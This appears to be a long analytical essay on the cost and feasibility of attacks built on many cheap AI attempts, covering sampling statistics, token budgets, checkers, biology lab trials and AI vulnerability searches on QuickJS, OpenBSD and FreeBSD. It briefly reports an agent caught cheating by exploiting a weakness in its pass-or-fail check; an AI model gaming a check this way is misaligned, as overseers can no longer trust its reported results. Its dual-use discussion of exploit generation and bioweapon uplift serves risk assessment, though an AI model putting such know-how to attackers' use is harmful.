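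The same group of very hard problems makes extrapolation risky. Kazdan and colleagues explain that a line fitted to a small number of attempts can capture the easy problems and miss the hard ones. Suppose the share of problems left unsolved after *k* attempts is 0.9 ÷ k + 0.1 ÷ k⁰·¹. The first term dominates early on, so a power law fitted to the values at 1 and 10 attempts predicts that about 0.5% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The formula gives 5%, ten times as many.

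Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate directly how difficulty varies across problems, again with a beta distribution, and use more of the test's attempts on the hardest ones. With 10,000 attempts in total, they predicted the results of 10,000 attempts on each problem much more accurately than earlier methods did. But their method assumes that every problem has some chance of success. A test with few attempts can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, and a determined attacker will eventually get through only if the rate is above zero.

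### Why one model fails in similar ways

Attempts can be statistically independent and still be very similar. A model that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again on the next run, with different wording. The low success rate already includes these repeated misunderstandings, but they help explain why some tasks remain unsolved after so many attempts.

The main source of variety between attempts is temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely next token. At a temperature of zero the model always picks the most likely token, so a thousand attempts may be little better than one. Chen and colleagues found that for one of their smaller models the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. Higher temperatures make each attempt less reliable, but they also make the attempts differ more, which helps when only one has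 to work.

However, according to *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026), common ways of adding randomness, such as raising the temperature, often fail to produce meaningful variety, and different models can give similar outputs to the same prompt. *UpSkill* (2026) describes this problem using an "effective number of attempts", which is *k* reduced according to how similar the attempts are.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs written by AI models, varying the model, programming language and prompt. Programs by the same model tended to fail on the same inputs. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to this overlap, changing the language made some, and changing the model made the most. Even different models often failed together, especially on unusual inputs, but a few pairs did so much less than others. A thousand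 attempts divided among several models would therefore probably have a better chance of success than a thousand from one model, though the gain would be smaller than the number of models suggests.

### Many short attempts or fewer long ones

An attacker with a budget of 100 million tokens could use them all in one long run or divide them among 100 short ones. The most direct evidence on this choice comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 on five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task five times with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five times without it. The researchers then calculated how coverage would change if the budget for one run were split equally among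 ten shorter runs.

| Benchmark | Total tokens | One run | Ten runs | Budget at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |
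| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |

Ten short runs helped most where the model only had to answer a question. On the three benchmarks where it used tools over many rounds, one long run did better until the total budget reached the millions, and ten runs did only slightly better after that. The FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. An attack on software is more like the tool-using tasks, so an attacker can't make attempts arbitrarily short to fit more of them into the same budget.

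Each task seems to have a minimum number of tokens, below which the success rate is practically zero. For 289 cybersecurity and software tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long one took millions, and a week-long one took billions, though individual tasks varied widely around this trend.

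AISI's cyber ranges, for example, are simulated networks without active defenses, in which an agent has to carry out a long attack after someone has gained entry. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An attacker who split 100 million tokens into 100 runs of 1 million would probably fail every time, while three runs of 33 million would each have a real chance of success.

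Abandoning a run early and starting over seldom helps. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) gave coding agents 75,000 tokens per task and tested 56 rules for restarting unpromising runs after 20,000 tokens. Under every rule, the agents solved fewer tasks and used more tokens on average than when they simply continued. A restarted agent had only 55,000 tokens left and had to redo its early work. This result applies to a fixed budget per task, but an attacker in a large-k attack can let each run finish and then pay for a full new one.

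*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) found something similar for reasoning problems. In all nine comparisons with equal total budgets, continuing a partial solution beat starting over, by a median of 31 percentage points. But with the largest budget tested, fresh starts reached the same success threshold in 11 of 13 cases, so the partial work seems mainly to have saved tokens.

An attacker could also save a promising state and branch from it, but this doesn't reliably beat starting afresh. *Returning to Development States* (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a cheaper Anthropic model, 1 million tokens for each trial on selected TerminalBench tasks. Three fresh attempts solved more overall than one run followed by up to two branches from saved states. On one task, though, branching led to success after 67% of the failed first runs, while fresh attempts succeeded 38% of the time.

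Longer runs also stop helping when the model no longer produces new ideas. McFadyen and colleagues ended a run when the model gave three equivalent answers in a row. Without feedback, more than 90% of runs ended this way on four of the five benchmarks, long before the tokens ran out. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), which studied agents that train other models, about 90% of the improvement on school mathematics came in the first half of the token budget. On harder tasks, the agent used the extra tokens to refine its original strategy but did not find a better one.

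### Equal gains at multiplied cost

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the tokens per attempt raised average success on cybersecurity tasks by about the same number of percentage points. As an illustration, AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. At that rate, another 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens.

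Falling prices have a less dramatic effect on such a curve. Emberson and Roodman estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. If token prices fell that fast, the same money would buy 3.7 more doublings each year, adding about 20 points in AISI's example. The list price of an existing model falls about 7% a year, which would add only about half a point.

Larger token budgets don't always improve scores much. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the budget for SWE-Bench Pro from 16 million to 30 million tokens added only 0.3 points, and that HealthBench scores stopped rising within the first 16,000 tokens. By contrast, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that performance on the cyber ranges would probably keep improving beyond 100 million tokens.

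The logarithmic curve also describes an average over many tasks. For a single hard target, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance of success while that chance is small, as long as each run is already long enough. At a success rate of 0.1% and a price of $20 per attempt, $1,000 buys a 5% chance of success. If the price falls to $2, the same money buys a 39% chance. Cheaper attempts can therefore raise the chance of success against one target far more than the average curve suggests, provided that success is possible at all.

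### Newer models and the number of attempts

McFadyen and colleagues found that, on all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from dividing their budget among ten runs. The rank correlations between release date and gain ranged from −0.33 to −0.73, where −1 would mean that each newer model gained less than the one before. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. The comparison included only six models, and part of the decline occurs because a model that usually succeeds with one run has little left to gain from ten.

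In a related analysis of six benchmarks, newer models also solved the tasks within their reach more consistently on five, including AISI's shorter cybersecurity tasks, and used fewer output tokens to solve them on four. But AISI reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

A single model generation can remove the need for many attempts at a given task. In AISI's tests, the newer of two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. At a 60% success rate, three attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success. At 30%, nine attempts give a 96% chance. Ten attempts are too few to estimate either model's success rate precisely, but both rates were clearly far above one in 1,000.

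The same Mythos version completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, although no earlier model had completed it. As models improve, the tasks that need thousands of attempts are increasingly ones that earlier models could not do. The tests provide little information about those tasks, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach only if at least two runs succeeded. A task that the model completes once in 1,000 attempts would almost never meet that standard.

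## Telling a working result from a failed one

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt worked, but an attacker also needs a checker to tell which attempt that was.

A checker's usefulness depends on its accuracy, speed and cost, and on whether it needs a human. It can pass a failed result (a false positive) or reject a working one (a false negative). Speed matters because 1,000 one-day checks, run one after another, would take almost three years. Human checkers are usually slow and expensive, and an expert who realizes what the results are for may refuse to help or report the attacker.

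### When tokens can buy a result

In January 2026, the security researcher Sean Heelan argued in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that the number of tokens a state or criminal group can use may soon limit its attacks more than the number of hackers it employs. He expected this only for tasks with two properties. First, an agent must be able to search for a solution without human help, and be capable enough that spending more tokens covers more of the possible solutions. Second, it must have a way to verify a solution accurately and quickly, also without a human.

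Heelan added the condition that the agent can search offline, away from the real target, and use the finished solution afterward. If it has to search inside the real environment, one wrong action may end the search permanently.

Writing exploits meets all these conditions, because a program can test each one on a private copy of the target.

Heelan tested this with a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript. He asked agents built on two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to write exploits for the flaw in six scenarios with different protections and goals. Each agent got ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, which cost about $30 a run with Opus 4.5. The agents wrote more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved every scenario and Opus 4.5 solved all but two. Most scenarios took less than an hour.

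GPT-5.2 needed 50 million tokens and just over three hours for the hardest scenario. That run cost about $50, but Heelan ran four agents at once and put the true cost closer to $150. The higher figure better reflects an attacker's costs because it includes the failed runs.

*AI and Security*, from heise online, reports that the models in the experiment had no published exploit to copy and that Heelan caught one of them trying to cheat. An agent searching for anything that passes a check may find a weakness in the check instead of a solution, so even a simple pass-or-fail test needs some care.

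Heelan cautioned that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox have at least ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex. He expected models to be able to exploit those too, now or soon, but wrote that nobody could be sure without spending the tokens to try. The QuickJS exploits relied on known gaps in the protections and did not break any protection in a new, general way.

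The experiment is only indirect evidence about attacks that need thousands of attempts, because the agents needed only a handful of runs. It does show that an attacker with a reliable checker can solve harder tasks by spending more. Heelan solved harder scenarios this way, and he reached the limit of his budget before the limit of the models.

### What an imperfect checker does

Suppose each attempt works with probability *p*, and a checker passes every working result along with a share *f* of the failed ones. Out of *k* attempts, about *pk* work and pass. Another (1 − *p*)*fk* fail but pass anyway. The *k* cancels, which leaves

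share of accepted results that work = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)f)

If 0.1% of attempts work and the attacker wrongly accepts 5% of the failed ones, about 2% of the accepted results work. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has about 51 accepted results, one of which works. After 10,000 attempts, there are about 510 accepted results and ten of them work, but the attacker is no better at picking them out.

On an easier task, where one attempt in ten worked, 69% of the results accepted by the same checker would work. For half of the accepted results to work when *p* is 0.1%, the checker could pass only about one in 1,000 failed results. A large-k attack therefore needs a much more accurate checker than most ordinary uses of a model do.

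False negatives matter less as long as attempts are cheap. A checker that rejects half of the working results only doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of false positives on two sets of short programming problems. They collected at least 200 solutions per problem from each model on one set and 50 on the other. They accepted programs that passed each benchmark's original tests, then used a much larger collection of tests to find which of those programs worked. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with an unlimited budget, because more attempts would not have removed the wrong programs that passed.

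This makes the falling price of AI less useful to attackers than it looks. Prices fall mostly because cheap new models replace more expensive ones. If the new model is weaker at the attacker's task, it will succeed less often and probably also produce more failures that look like successes.

Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts are worth making if a false positive does harm. They gave each correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty of between 0 and 8 for each false positive, and treated attempts as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

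In the formula above, *k* makes no difference, but the formula covers only a single task. In a set of tasks, the first few attempts solve the easy ones, and later attempts go to the hard ones, where false positives are more likely. Stroebl and colleagues found that the false-positive rate rose steeply with *k* for some models and gradually for others. For the models with a gradual rise, the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty for a false positive was low. They tested only programming, with models that are now old, and did not try to estimate the penalty in any real use.

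When a result passes a rough check but then fails, how much the attacker loses depends on the task. An exploit that fails on a private copy of the target wastes almost nothing, while a synthesis plan that fails wastes a laboratory trial.

### When the final check is a laboratory trial

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that language models can't run experiments to produce new empirical knowledge. A model can write and criticize a synthesis plan, but someone has to test the plan in a laboratory to find out whether it works.

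Suppose an attempt at a plan costs $1, a trial costs $2,000, and, as before, *p* is 0.1% and *f* is 5%. These figures are invented to show how the costs divide. For each plan that works, the attacker pays about $1,000 for attempts and then $102,000 to try the 51 plans that pass the rough check. Free tokens would reduce the total by about 1%.

| Case | Attempts | Trials | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
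| Starting figures | 1,000 | 51 | $103,000 |
| Attempts become free | 1,000 | 51 | $102,000 |
| Trials cost half as much | 1,000 | 51 | $52,000 |
| Checker passes 1% of failed plans, not 5% | 1,000 | 11 | $23,000 |
| Model succeeds once in 100 attempts | 100 | 6 | $12,000 |
| No checker before the trial | 1,000 | 1,000 | $2 million |

A better model or a better checker would therefore change the attacker's costs far more than cheaper tokens would. Time is a separate obstacle. If each trial took two weeks, running 51 in a row would take about two years.

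The table also assumes that a correct plan always works when the attacker carries it out. If it worked in only one trial in ten, an attacker who tried each plan once would need ten times as many plans and trials, for a total of about $1 million. False negatives therefore cost far more here than in software. After a failed trial, the attacker may not know whether the plan was wrong or was carried out badly.

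A failed trial can show what went wrong, which may improve the next plan. How much an attacker learns this way depends on experience. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their coauthors, from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, argue that biosecurity experts rely too much on the inexperience of would-be attackers. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks and learn to spot common failures in weeks or months, but needs years to learn to diagnose failures that no documentation covers. These estimates come from the scientists' own laboratory experience, not a controlled study, but they suggest that a beginner could learn to do a trial long before learning to interpret an unusual failure.

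### Evidence from people who used models

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomized trial of whether models help beginners with complex laboratory work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked without guidance on five tasks. Half could use leading models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet. Everyone could attempt each task as many times as they liked.

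Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did 5 of the 76 without (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. The people with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, though never by a statistically significant margin, and they tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

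The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Beginners also had trouble judging the models' answers. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". On the one task that enough people completed to analyze, participants who used more tokens per session were not significantly more likely to succeed, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out a sizable effect.

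*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez et al., 2026), a later reading of the transcripts, puts more of the blame on the models. It looks at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 of the people with models as having asked for the right materials. But many had asked for several alternatives, and according to the notebooks, only 29 used the right materials with the right method. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56.

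That choice needed no laboratory skill, because participants could have made it entirely on a computer. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and they expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit. They can't show that the 27 people who used the wrong materials would have succeeded with the right ones, so 41% may be too high for the group as a whole.

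The trial therefore can't establish how much 2026 models help beginners. Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate, since the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The work may also have been easier than it would be for an attacker, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks.

On tasks that people can do entirely on a computer, models help beginners much more. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave beginners difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those who could use models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Yet the models working alone often did better than the people using them, so people must sometimes have failed to get or recognize the model's best answer. The researchers also had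 an answer key, which someone with a new plan doesn't have.

Developers' own tests of newer models are more worrying. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to significantly help people with basic technical training produce known chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that the model cannot yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who otherwise lack the ability.

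The strongest evidence for concern about Mythos 5 came from a test with a beneficial goal. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a scientific strategy. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge of the subject outscored all three teams that had it. Independent experts estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But like the computer tasks, this test was of plans, which the experts graded on paper.

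Anthropic also found that people had to use their own expertise to separate the model's promising ideas from speculation. Chemists reported that the model presented figures with equal confidence whether it had found them in a source or made them up, so they had to recalculate them. Separately, five teams wrote plans for harmful scenarios, and experts found critical gaps in every plan. Anthropic could not test the model's biological designs in practice, so it does not know whether they would work. Without a laboratory, nobody can measure *p* for such a task or use it to estimate how many successes a given budget would produce.

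The trial and the system card both found that users struggled to tell good output from bad. Their other results don't contradict each other, because the trial measured completed laboratory work by beginners using mid-2025 models, while Anthropic mostly measured written work by better-qualified people using a model from a year later.

### Models as checkers

If models keep getting better at biology, they may also get better at recognizing a correct plan, and an attacker could then use them in place of the expert. Cheap tokens would let the attacker pay for many checks of each plan. Suppose one check passes 5% of the plans that would fail. Two independent checks would both pass only 0.25% of them, and three would all pass 0.0125%. Of the plans that passed all three, 89% would work, so the attacker would need little more than one trial.

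This already seems to work in software. The essay *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked* (2026), by a veteran security researcher, describes how Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic looks for flaws in programs. He runs a model over a project many times, starting from a different file each time, and then has the model judge each report in a separate run. The essay puts the success rate at "almost 100%" but doesn't give the number of reports he tested or the number of real flaws the second run rejected. Still, a false report of a software flaw is easy to expose, so an inaccurate checker would soon have become obvious.

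Checks by the same model are unlikely to be independent, though. Programs written by the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and a model that writes a mistaken plan may well approve the same mistake when it rereads the plan. If 1% of failed plans contain errors that every available model misses, *f* can't fall below 1% however many checks the attacker buys. In the earlier example, the cost stays at about $23,000, nearly all of which still pays for trials.

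Checks by different models would catch more errors than repeated checks by one model. Some models may also learn to predict experimental results. Anthropic used a partner company's unpublished results to test whether models could predict which of a set of harmless biological designs had worked in the laboratory. Mythos 5 did better than every other Claude model in the test, and Anthropic noted that such predictions could be used to filter designs and raise the share worth testing.

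But Anthropic could measure the accuracy of those predictions only because the partner had already done the experiments. If a model predicted that a plan would work, an attacker with no such results would not know whether the plan's chance of working was 90% or 2%. The attacker might still be right to trust the model, but could find out only by paying for trials.

An attacker may do better with a model that succeeds more often. If half of its plans worked, the attacker would need two trials on average and no checker. That would be a serious danger, but it would come from a more capable model rather than from thousands of cheap attempts with an old one.

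### Searches that one mistake can end

Breaking into a live network is also hard to attempt repeatedly, even though the attacker can usually see what worked. Heelan lists several stages of an intrusion that an agent can't complete in advance, including moving between machines, keeping access and removing data. The agent has to do some of its searching inside the real network. If the defenders notice a wrong move, they can shut the agent out, and the attacker may lose the whole operation. Wei and colleagues allowed only one attempt for this kind of setting.

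A simple model shows why money helps so little here. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, gets the attacker thrown out with probability *d*, and otherwise changes nothing. Then

chance of ever succeeding = p ÷ (p + d)

If *p* is 0.1% and *d* is 1%, the chance is 9%, and the search lasts 91 attempts on average. An attacker who can afford a million attempts has the same 9% chance as one who can afford 1,000. Lower prices can't raise this chance, but better models could, by succeeding more often or by making fewer moves that defenders notice.

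Heelan thought his experiment provided less information about this kind of work. Anthropic had reported that a Chinese hacking group was using its models to run attacks, which he took as evidence that organizations were trying to automate intrusions. To gauge real progress, he suggested watching the market for agents that keep companies' computer systems running, because they also work in a live environment where one mistake, such as deleting the main database, can be final. In January 2026 he knew of no company that had fully automated that job. But he argued that if models can be built to do it and to write software, it would be odd to think they can't do this kind of hacking.

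AISI's later results on simulated networks provide only partial evidence, because those networks had no active defenses and *d* was effectively zero.

Being thrown out matters much less to an attacker who doesn't care which network they break into. With a 9% chance of success on each network, such an attacker would need to try about 11 networks per success. At 91 attempts per network, that is 1,000 attempts, the same number as if the networks were undefended. The defenses would still add the work of finding new targets and the risk that an investigation leads back to the attacker, but they would not increase the token bill.

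## The cost of one success against software

Software suits an attacker whose attempts are cheap, because a program can often check the results. To estimate how much money such an attack will take, the attacker needs the cost per success, which includes the failed attempts. The price per token, the cost per attempt and the cost of the one run that worked can all understate the total.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes reporting the cost per success alongside the success rate, and gives results for a leading model on two of the company's own challenges. On a challenge involving a misused encryption scheme, the model succeeded in 1.7% of runs at an average of $3.81 a run, or $224 per success. On the other, which required moving through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, it succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 a run, or $965 per success.

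The successful runs cost much less, $2.87 on the first challenge and $7.15 on the second, because a run stops when it reaches its goal, while a failing run usually continues to its limit. A success on the network challenge takes about 24 runs. Pricing all 24 at $7.15 gives a total of $172, less than a fifth of the real cost.

Irregular argues that evaluators should treat a challenge as practically solved if the average cost of a success is manageable, even when each attempt has only a small chance of succeeding. That is reasonable when failed attempts have no consequences, but Irregular says this is true of only some attacks. The $965 is also an average, and an attacker who wanted a 95% chance of success would have to budget about three times as much, or $2,900.

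### How long to let each run go

Given the gap between $7.15 and $40.18, an attacker might save money by stopping runs early. If every win on the network challenge came before the run had cost $15, an attacker who stopped all runs at $15 would pay at most $360 per success. But a $1 limit might stop every run before it could succeed, and the attacker would then pay only for failures.

AISI and Irregular jointly tested models released by the end of November 2025 to find the best limit on run length, using some of each organization's private cybersecurity tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 rounds. Both used software that condensed the record of earlier work, so the agents could continue after the full record became too long for the model to read at once.

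A run at AISI's limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 on easier challenges and up to $20 on medium and most hard ones. A few of the hardest approached $100.

On the difficult tasks, the cost per success first fell and then rose as the limit increased. With a very low limit, almost every run fails, so the total cost is divided among very few successes. A higher limit gives more runs time to finish, but beyond some point the extra tokens mostly go to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake, is following a useless idea, or can't solve the problem at all. Raising the limit lowers the cost per success only while the additional successes cost less than the current average.

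Raising the token limit on each run can increase the success rate but also make each success more expensive. In AISI's illustration, a model succeeds in 5% of runs with a limit of 2 million tokens and in 30% with a limit of 50 million. If every run used its whole limit, a success would take an average of 40 million tokens at the lower limit and about 167 million at the higher one.

But an attacker with one particular target can't always use the cheaper limit. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. For those tasks, 10-million-token runs might never have succeeded, however many the attacker tried. An attacker doesn't know in advance whether the target needs the higher limit, and has to pay for runs to find out.

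AISI warns that its samples were too small to estimate the success rates precisely, so it is also uncertain which limit is cheapest.

### Cheaper tokens and the cost of a solution

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer tested agents on 39 challenges from Cybench, a benchmark drawn from professional hacking contests. In each challenge, the agent has to find a hidden string, for example by breaking into a practice system. The researchers ran each challenge three times per model, for 117 runs per model, and stopped any run whose cost reached $2.10.

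The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 86.4% of the challenges and never refused, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%. DeepSeek's tokens are cheaper, and each of its tool calls cost about a sixth as much as one of GPT-5.5's, but it averaged 145 calls per run, compared with 21 for GPT-5.5. A run therefore cost slightly more with DeepSeek, at 42 cents compared with 36.

The published cost per solved challenge appears to be three times too high. Kassianik and colleagues seem to have divided the cost of all three rounds of testing by the average number of challenges solved in one round. For example, the Claude Opus 4.8 runs cost $94.58 in total, but one round of 39 runs, each with a $2.10 limit, could have cost no more than $81.90, so the total must cover more than one round. The last column below gives the cost of all 117 runs divided by the total number of successes.

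| Model | Solved | Tool calls per run | Cost of all runs | Published cost per success | Corrected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 21 | $42.47 | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.4% | 145 | $48.88 | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79.5% | 34 | $40.66 | $1.31 | $0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 24 | $94.58 | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, stopped at $0.80 | 76.1% | 96 | $30.43 | $1.03 | $0.34 |

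The correction doesn't change the ranking. DeepSeek still has the cheapest successes in the table, but only in the last row, where the researchers recalculated its results as if each run had stopped at 80 cents. The first 89 successes cost 34 cents each. Letting runs continue from 80 cents to $2.10 cost another $18.45 and added about 12 successes, at roughly $1.50 each. This increase in the cost per success is the rising part of the curve that AISI and Irregular describe.

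Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 runs before making a single tool call, so its score of zero does not measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs but still succeeded 11 times for a total of $1.55, or 14 cents per success, because refusals cost almost nothing. The 14-cent figure would not help an attacker whose task Sol refused every time. In a later test, after OpenAI had verified the researchers' account, Sol solved 87.2%, though other things may also have changed between the two tests.

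GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash usually solved these challenges on the first try, so the study is better evidence about the price of an attempt than about attacks that need many attempts. The challenges are also public and date from 2024 or earlier, so some solutions may have been in the models' training data.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work. The agents searched the logs of a simulated company for evidence of two attacks and answered 31 questions about them. Extra money made less difference than it had on the hacking challenges. Doubling DeepSeek's limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score from 73.0% to 73.9% of the available points, which could easily be chance. Going beyond 80 cents had added 10 percentage points for DeepSeek and 19 for Opus 4.8 on the hacking challenges, but it added nothing for DeepSeek and 3 points for Opus on the investigation.

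According to the researchers, an agent that has missed the important field in the logs tends to spend extra money on more of the wrong kind of search. Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls, while DeepSeek earned 73.0% with 4,450.

If this holds more widely, cheaper tokens help attackers more than they help the people who investigate attacks. But the evidence is limited. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 7 points on the investigation and 3 on the hacking challenges. Opus 4.8 could also earn half of the investigation points from the questions alone, without the logs, so it may have remembered some of the answers. Defenders also do other work, such as searching their own programs for flaws, where they can make the same cheap attempts as attackers.

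### A thousand runs on OpenBSD

The clearest public example of a large-k search on real software comes from Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. The researchers, all at Anthropic, ran Claude Mythos Preview about 1,000 times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash machines running the system.

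The run that found the old flaw cost under $50. Carlini and colleagues say this number makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Someone who wanted that flaw would have had to pay for the other runs too. At $50, the successful run is 0.25% of the cost of a $20,000 search.

The 1,000 runs were spread across different files rather than repeating one identical task. The researchers asked the model to rate each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw, then started agents on the highest-rated files first. Most of the money therefore went on searching files where this flaw could not be found. Repeating the same run 1,000 times on the wrong file would have cost about as much and would not have found it.

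Even a person who knew the right file could not count on finding the flaw for $50, because one successful run doesn't establish a success rate. If the model found the flaw in one out of five runs on that file, the cost per success would be $250.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) objects to calling the flaw a "$20,000 bug", because that sum paid for the whole search. If "several dozen" findings means 24 to 48, each reported finding cost at most $417 to $833. The cost per success would be higher if some findings were duplicates or had no effect on security. For an attacker who could use only the most serious flaw, it would be the full $20,000.

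These figures also leave out the cost of having people check the results. Anthropic hired professional security contractors to review reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. An attacker could skip much of that review, since it is partly meant to avoid wasting the maintainers' time.

Anthropic ran a similar search on FFmpeg, a widely used program for processing video. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws. During these runs, an automatic tool detected memory errors, and Carlini and colleagues had not yet seen it raise a false alarm.

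### Whether small models could have found the same flaws

Stanislav Fort, who founded the security company AISLE, responded in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that much cheaper models could have done a large part of this work. He gave eight models some background and the section of code containing another flaw Anthropic had showcased, this one in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight recognized the flaw, including an open-weight model that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder, and only one of the eight fully explained it.

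Fort acknowledged that this did not test whether the models could find flaws without help. He later gave six of the models a corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. Only one recognized it as safe every time. Three reported a flaw in all three runs, so their correct answers on the original code are weaker evidence than they first appeared.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the choice of code had helped the models. The company, which sells tools for finding flaws in software, gave five models the whole file containing each of the two flaws and ran each model eight times per flaw. The models named the right part of the file as their main finding in only three of those 80 tests. When Semgrep supplied just the relevant section, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 identified at least part of the flaw in all 32 of their tests, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still missed the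 OpenBSD flaw every time.

These results support the view that most of the cost comes from choosing where to look. A whole operating system has thousands of files, and Semgrep's models had trouble even after someone had picked the right file.

Fort's answer, in *System Over Model*, was to check every file in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the system. A simple program sent each of the roughly 35,000 files to GPT-5.4-nano, a very cheap OpenAI model, which described the file, looked for flaws and then reviewed its own findings. This scan, a scan of OpenBSD and tests of six models cost under $100 in total, or less than a third of a cent per FreeBSD file. Maintainers have confirmed some of the flaws the program found. In a separate test on the file with Anthropic's FreeBSD flaw, GPT-5.4-nano found it in two of three runs and raised no false alarm on the corrected version.

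The better result may come from the program around the model. Fort had written the model's instructions for this general class of flaw, while Semgrep used a plain request. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) found a similar effect in a deliberately vulnerable practice network. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $3.63 per confirmed finding with specialized software around it and $8.26 without it, partly because the model alone used tokens on imaginary findings.

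However, Fort's scan, which cost under $100, moved much of the cost from searching to checking. It produced hundreds of possible flaws, many of them wrong, and Fort used stronger AI tools to review the best 30 to 40. If a person instead spent an hour on each of 40 candidates, the review would cost $6,000 at $150 an hour, the rate the practice-network study assumes for a junior tester.

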